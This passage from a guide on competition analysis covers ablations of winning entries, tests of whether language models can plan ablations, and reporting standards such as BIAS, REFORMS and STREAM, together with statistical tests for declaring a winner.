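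This kind of ablation takes little compute because both techniques operate after training. To test a training method or a loss function, the organisers would have had to retrain the systems. Even so, they could not test ensembling or test-time augmentation in four classification entries. Two teams had not supplied their programs, one had merged its ensemble into a single model, and one had fused very different models in a way that made them hard to separate.

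### Collecting methods and combining the best parts

Organisers need to know what an entry contains before they can run ablations on it. *Towards impactful challenges* recommends asking every participant to fill in a fact sheet covering techniques, computing resources and time spent. Organisers should announce it in the last days of the contest, before people move on, and encourage weaker teams to answer too, because a survey of winners alone cannot show whether the losers did the same things. The guide also suggests dividing entries into steps, such as preprocessing, training and ensembling, and testing the options that teams chose at each step. It warns that entries do not always divide cleanly, and advises organisers with project funding to plan at least a year for work after the contest.

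The DREAM organisers' rules made it easier to find out why an entry won. They banned outside data, so every model learned from the same 6.7 million sequences, and they banned ensembles because these would raise scores without showing which type of model was best. They then divided the top three models into interchangeable blocks and tested all combinations, some of which beat the original entries. Four blocks with three options each would make 81 combinations, which is feasible for small models but not for large ones, so the winner's small size probably helped. Because each block came from a working system, this method is closer to swapping blocks than removing them, and it avoids having to decide what a network with a missing block should look like.

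Combining the best parts can also reveal that a winning entry included a part it did not need. In a 2025 Kaggle contest, entrants predicted the three-dimensional shapes of RNA molecules. *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top entry copied the shapes of similar known molecules for some targets and used a deep-learning model for others. Its score rose from 0.577 to 0.593 when the organisers dropped the deep-learning model. With only 20 targets, a few molecules could account for that gain.

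The organisers then built a new model, RNAPro, from the known shapes, the training data and other ideas that different teams had contributed. It scored 0.640, and removing its inputs showed that the known shapes were the most important. A simpler program, which ran three existing entries and selected among their predictions, scored 0.635. Both scores were measured on the contest's test set after its results had shown which ideas worked there, so Lee and colleagues say that RNAPro still needs a blind test on new molecules.

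### Can AI systems plan ablations?

Some AI agents run ablations to improve their own contest entries. *MLE-STAR* (2025) describes an agent that writes a script to change parts of its current solution and measure the effect, then uses the results to choose which block of code to work on next. It receives summaries of its earlier ablations so that it moves on to other parts, and it is instructed not to load the test data. Finding the most promising block requires less precision than establishing why an entry won.

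In *AblationBench*, Abramovich and Chechik (2025) tested whether language models can plan ablations for research papers. In one task, which covered 83 papers with 230 ablations, a model read a paper up to the end of its method section and proposed five ablations. The researchers compared these with the ablations run for the paper. In the other task, a model read one of 350 full conference submissions and proposed two missing ablations, which the researchers compared with the reviewers' requests. Three language models voted on whether each proposal matched. Their verdicts had a kappa of 0.62 with human ones, so the scores are approximate.

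The best system, GPT-5.4 with a single prompt, found 45% of the ablations on average across the two tasks, and a third of its proposals matched one of them. Letting models work as agents, with tools and several steps, did not help. Ten doctoral students did better on a small sample of the first task, with an F1 of 0.66 against 0.43 for GPT-5.4. Newer models may have narrowed this gap.

Models were better at proposing to remove a component than to modify one. When they did propose modifications, they often suggested changing a hyperparameter rather than replacing a central component with a sensible alternative. For an organiser, this is the most important weakness, because Krishnamachari considers replacement the most rigorous design when a natural substitute exists, and choosing the substitute takes knowledge of the field.

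A model with a good plan can still score low, because it can propose a useful ablation that the authors never ran. Abramovich and Chechik checked 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals by hand and found that 58 matched the authors' ablations and only seven others were valuable. The other 40 were neither. A high score shows that a model picked the same parts as the authors, but it doesn't measure whether the model planned equal tuning budgets, repeated runs or tests of interactions. An organiser could use a model to draft a list of parts to remove, but should still decide on the substitutes, the combinations and the tuning budget.

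## Writing the report and judging someone else's

Organisers need to report a competition in enough detail for a stranger to check it. Common rules for doing this go back to *Is the winner really the best?* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018), a survey of biomedical image analysis competitions. The team collected every such competition they could find up to the end of 2016, 150 in all, with 549 tasks. They listed 53 facts that a reader needs to interpret a competition and checked which of them the organisers had published.

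### What the 2018 survey found

The median task reported 64% of the 53 facts. Organisers almost always named their metric, but they often left out what a reader would need to judge the result:

| Information | Share of tasks that reported it |
|---|---|
| Metric | 96% |
| Number of test cases | 77% |
| Why the organisers chose the metric | 23% |
| How they treated missing results | 18% |
| Whether teams could use other training data | 15% |
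| Statistical tests | 6% |
| Treatment of uncertainty | 5% |

Maier-Hein and colleagues recomputed the rankings of 56 tasks from 2015 in which algorithms outlined structures in medical images. One metric, the Hausdorff distance, measures the largest gap between the predicted and the true outline. When they switched to a version that ignores the most extreme 5% of distances, the algorithm ranked last of ten in one task moved to first. In some tasks, a different way of averaging over cases changed almost every team's rank. Rankings based on different annotators' outlines of the same images differed in 2 of 13 comparisons under the Dice score and in 8 of 13 under the trimmed distance.

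With scoring that ignores missing cases, a quarter of the 419 algorithms that had not won would have come first if their teams had submitted only the most plausible results.

The median task had only 20 test cases, so unstable rankings were to be expected.

### What later audits found

Those competitions are now at least ten years old, and later audits have looked mainly at papers that propose new methods. *Is the winner really the best?* suggests that the in-house tests in such papers may be worse than competitions, because competition organisers work in public and usually take more care.

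*Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2023) found confidence intervals in 10% of the papers it surveyed from three medical-imaging journals in 2022. In *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024), Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues read all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference. Of these, 83% claimed to beat the state of the art, 55% gave no measure of variation and one gave a confidence interval. They could reconstruct the interval for 77 papers, and its median width was 0.03, three times the median gap between the two best methods. In 65% of the 77, the second-best method's score fell within the best method's interval. This does not prove the claims false, because the methods ran on the same images and only a paired comparison can test the difference between them.

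A follow-up came closer to a paired comparison. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 347 papers from the same conference, and found significance tests in only 13% of those on classification and 10% of those on outlining. Few papers publish results per case, so they estimated from other datasets how often two methods agree. They then calculated the probability that each paper's best method was not really better than the second best:

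| Probability that the lead is not real | Classification papers | Outlining papers |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Above 30% | 58% | 25% |

The 86% is the share of papers with weak evidence, not the share of false claims. The 5% threshold is also fairly lenient. The same kind of calculation gives a probability of about 2% that entry A is no better than entry B, but the two tie under the bird competition's rules.

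A reported confidence interval may be unreliable. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested several ways of computing intervals on 24 tasks with 19 models each. A reliable interval needed between a few dozen and several thousand cases, depending on the metric, the interval method and the way of averaging, so a report should name the interval method it used. Researchers can still publish a claim to have the best method without giving an interval, but the US Food and Drug Administration, as the paper points out, requires intervals from companies seeking approval for medical devices that use AI.

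### Five standards and who enforces them

Maier-Hein, Martel and colleagues (2019) cut the 2018 list to 42 items and made it a formal standard, *BIAS*, for reports on biomedical image competitions. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) lists 32 items for research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. That can include competitions such as the Fragile Families Challenge, in which teams predicted children's life outcomes and the organisers used the results to study how predictable such outcomes are.

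A related standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological safety tests of AI models. These tests check for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and AI companies publish the results in "model reports".

| Standard | Applies to | Typical demands | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIAS | Competitions in biomedical imaging | Submissions per team, treatment of missing results, who saw the test labels and when | MICCAI, for the design; authors of the final report use it voluntarily |
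| REFORMS | Science that rests on a model's performance | The population, why the sample represents it, checks for leaks, uncertainty | Referees and journals that choose to |
| NeurIPS paper checklist | Every paper submitted to the conference | Claims that match the results, limitations, a way to reproduce them | NeurIPS rejects papers without it, but accepts "No" with a reason |
| NeurIPS competition guidelines | Proposals | Suitable metrics, baselines, tie-breaks, safeguards against gaming | Reviewers of the proposal |
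| STREAM | Chemical and biological tests in model reports | Number of runs, uncertainty, results that would overturn the conclusion | Nobody; outsiders can score a report against it |

MICCAI has the strictest enforcement. According to its *Call for Challenges* for 2026, MICCAI rejects incomplete design documents without review. It registers each accepted design on Zenodo, a public archive that keeps old versions, and must approve any later change to the metric or the ranking. But the organisers' listed duties end with a conference session to present the results, so they don't have to write a full report.

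The NeurIPS paper checklist is weaker on uncertainty. Its example of an acceptable "No" is a paper that leaves out error bars because they would take too much computation. That is a fair reason not to retrain a large model ten times, but it does not excuse a missing interval over test cases, which a laptop can compute from existing predictions.

The NeurIPS competition guidelines ask reviewers to judge the design itself. The other four standards mainly check whether information is present, so a badly designed study can satisfy them. McCaslin and colleagues say so about STREAM.

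### Do checklists change practice?

Kapoor and colleagues cite the NeurIPS checklist, introduced in 2019, which recommended sharing code and data. About half of the papers submitted in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce them, and more than 75% did in 2019. A comparison of two years cannot separate the checklist's effect from a general trend towards sharing code.

The record on statistics is worse. *Confidence intervals uncovered* cites a figure from the same NeurIPS programme, in which authors judged that error bars did not apply to their results in 36% of papers. MICCAI has had a checklist item on reporting variation since 2021, but more than half of its 2023 segmentation papers reported none.

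Compulsory forms are better at getting answers. For its 2018 competitions, MICCAI made organisers fill in at least 90% of 40 required items. The median proposal contained all 40, whereas earlier competitions had published a median of 53%. This shows that organisers can supply the information when somebody checks, but not that their answers are good. Registration has also given readers a record of design changes. By June 2020, organisers of 8 of that year's 28 MICCAI competitions had logged changes, mostly to the schedule because of the pandemic.

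STREAM is too new for such a comparison. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to three model reports from spring 2025, all older than the standard. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. On a virology test, Google DeepMind's report gave confidence intervals but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's gave human scores but no intervals, so each company could have improved its report by adopting another's practice.

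### An outline organised by claims

*Towards impactful challenges* offers a template that covers the background, the story of the competition and its lessons, in that order. It works well as a narrative, but a reader who wants to check a claim has to search for the evidence. The outline below keeps most of the template's contents and arranges them by the four claims a result may support.

| Part of the report | Claim it supports | What it contains |
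|---|---|---|
| Plan and changes | All four | The design as it stood on opening day, and each later change with its date, reason and effect on the result |
| Scores | This entry scored higher on these cases | Registrations, valid entries and submissions per team; baselines and null entries; all scores, including those of failed and disqualified entries; results per case |
| New cases | It would score higher on new cases of the same kind | Number of independent cases, intervals, paired tests, rank intervals, results on outside data |
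| Retraining | The method would do better if its makers trained it again | The score of every re-run, or a statement that nobody retrained the entries |
| Causes | A named part of the method is the reason | Ablations, with the tuning given to each version, and ideas that did not help |
| Limits | All four | Cases that most entries got wrong, flaws found during the contest, and claims left untested |

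The rules of the bird competition did not name the paired test, so the organisers should report that they chose the exact McNemar test after seeing the scores, and that the uncorrected version would have given A the whole prize. Readers then have the information they need to disagree with the choice.

A small change in method can also hide a difference between models. In its 2025 report on o3, OpenAI used a multiple-choice version of a virology test, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which made the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling.

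Such details are easy to forget, so *Towards impactful challenges* advises organisers to keep a log while the competition runs. The log should record corrected flaws, cheating, popular forum posts and sudden jumps in the scores.

Weak entries belong in the report too. In a contest on reconstructing particle tracks, the entry in 100th place had accidentally specialised in abnormal tracks, and it interested the physicists because it found tracks that the leading entries tended to miss. Failed ideas are also worth a paragraph, since reporting them saves the next team from repeating the work. Authors can submit them to NeurIPS, which introduced "Negative Results" as a type of paper in its 2026 reviewing guidelines and whose Evaluations & Datasets Track invites both negative results and analyses of competitions.

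The most useful attachment is a file of results per case. For the bird competition, it would have a row for each of the 1,000 images and a column for each of the 100 entries, with a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each wrong one. The file would be about 200 kilobytes, and anyone could use it to build a table like the one of 60 against 40 for any of the 4,950 pairs of entries. BIAS accepts averages instead, so an organiser can complete the checklist without releasing the file. Organisers who want to reuse the test images can shuffle the rows, using the same order for every entry, which keeps the comparisons paired without showing teams which of their answers were right.

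They should publish the file with the report rather than offering it "on request". Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share data on request, and 93% of those authors did not share it.

### Wording the claims

The sentence that people want to write about the bird competition is "A is the best method for naming birds". The data support this instead:

> On a random sample of 1,000 of this season's sightings, entry A named 86.0% of the birds correctly and entry B 84.0%. A's lead of 2.0 points (95% interval 0.0 to 4.0, normal approximation) is not significant at the 5% level (exact McNemar test, p = 0.057), so A and B share first place. Both were more accurate than the organisers' baseline. Nobody retrained either system.

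The version above gives the size of the lead, its interval, the test and the scope. It compares the two systems without comparing their methods. The sentence about the baseline assumes that the organisers have also tested that difference. Naming both statistical methods matters here because the interval just excludes zero but the exact test just misses significance.

Other tempting sentences need similar treatment:

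| Tempting sentence | Sentence that the data support |
|---|---|
| A and B are equally good. | The test does not separate A and B, and A's true lead could be as large as 4 points. |
| A beats all its rivals. | Of its three closest rivals, A was significantly more accurate than C and D (Holm-corrected p = 0.038 and 0.016) but not B. |
| Users can expect 86% accuracy. | A's 86.0% was the highest of 100 scores, so it is probably slightly too high. |
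| A won because of its special enlargement network. | Replacing the network with ordinary enlargement lowered A's score by 0.5 points, or five images, with one training run of each version. |

The last row uses the invented ablation from the previous section. The sentences in the second column may be dull, but readers can check every one.

### Reading someone else's report

A reviewer should leave the description of the winning method until last, because it is usually the most persuasive part and the least tested. A better order is:

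1. Read the abstract and conclusion, and note which of the four claims each sentence makes.
2. Compare the design from before the opening date with what the organisers did. If no dated design exists, assume that they could have chosen the weights and tie-breaks after seeing the scores.
3. Count the independent cases, for instance patients instead of images, and convert the lead into a number of cases.
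4. Look at the baselines and null entries to see what the winning score is worth.
5. Find out what the error bars cover: test cases, training runs or both.
6. Recompute one important number from the released results.
7. Read the explanation of why the winner won, and check each reason against an ablation.

The third step can take only seconds. When the metric is accuracy, a lead of five images or fewer is never significant at the 5% level under the exact McNemar test. Even if A alone is right on five images and B alone on none, the p-value is $2\times(1/2)^5=0.0625$. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, the median classification paper had 500 test images and the median lead was 1 point, which together make five images. A larger lead may still not be significant, because it also has to be large compared with the number of images on which the systems disagree. The same study has charts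 that reviewers can use to find the probability of a false claim for a given lead and test-set size. The recommended test set for a 1-point lead in accuracy is at least eight times the usual 500 images.

Some reports present a leaderboard as if it were an analysis. The signs include:

- The best score is in bold, with no interval or test. More than 80% of the 2023 MICCAI papers highlighted their best results in this way.
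- Scores have more digits than the test set allows. With 1,000 images, accuracy cannot have a fourth decimal place.
- The section on insights describes what the top three teams built, without any comparison with weaker teams or any ablation.
- The report covers only some of the teams and does not explain the selection.
- Nobody can tell how many times each team submitted to the test set.
- The text gives the number of participants and the prize money but not the baseline's score.

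One of these signs alone may just reflect a page limit, and a reviewer can ask for the missing item. Authors who have the data can answer most of these requests in less than a day.

### The cost for small organisers

The strongest practical complaint about these reporting standards is that they favour large institutes. The design document for the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ)'s *Endoscopic Vision Challenge 2026* (2026) is 85 pages long, although it covers several tasks and BIAS requires a set of answers for each. Checking code takes even longer. Editors of a journal issue on the Fragile Families Challenge spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 papers and succeeded with seven. Small organisers also have to pay for hosting. MIDL, a conference on deep learning in medical imaging, offers in its *Call for challenges* to waive a basic fee of €5,000, but organisers still pay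 for storage and computing.

Some researchers object to these demands. Ben Recht, who worked on the new ImageNet test set, complains of "statistics creep" at NeurIPS in *standard error of what now* (2025). The 2021 NeurIPS checklist had one line on error bars, which Recht finds reasonable as a check on whether a result is stable. The 2023 version added other information about statistical significance. Recht has a point about rules that apply to every paper, since some contributions do not depend on a small difference between two scores, but a competition that awards a prize for the higher score does.

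Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that reporting rules are a burden but reply that the same errors keep recurring without them. They let authors and referees decide which items are relevant. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough. Shared forms and tools also save work. The biomedical imaging symposium ISBI announced a single proposal system with MICCAI in its *Call for challenges* (2023). MICCAI's *Special Interest Group for Biomedical Image Analysis Challenges* offers free online tools for choosing metrics and analysing rankings.

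The cost also depends on the claim. For the bird competition, the first six items below use files that the organisers already have:

| Item | Extra work | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| File of results per case | Under an hour | Whether any two entries really differ |
| Paired interval and test for the top entries | Under an hour | Whether the winner's lead could be luck |
| Scores of baselines and null entries | None after a trial run | What the winning score is worth |
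| Submissions per team | A query to the platform | How much a team could have tuned to the test set |
| Dated plan with a list of changes | A few hours | Which choices came after the scores |
| List of claims not tested | A few minutes | Where the evidence stops |
| Second set of labels | Weeks of volunteers' time | Whether labelling errors affect the order |
| Retraining and ablations | Up to thousands of GPU hours | Whether the method, or one part of it, deserves the credit |

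An organiser with no budget can complete the first six rows and leave the claims about retraining and causes open. The report would be short, but it would support its claim about the test images and show how far that claim extends to new ones. If time is short, the file of per-case results should come first, because other people can use it to run the paired tests and compute the rank intervals themselves.

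Organisers may be shorter of time than money. NeurIPS wanted its 2026 competitions finished by the end of October and scheduled the workshops for 11 and 12 December, which leaves about six weeks for analysis. They can present the scores and paired tests at the workshops and submit the slower analyses to the following year's Evaluations & Datasets Track.
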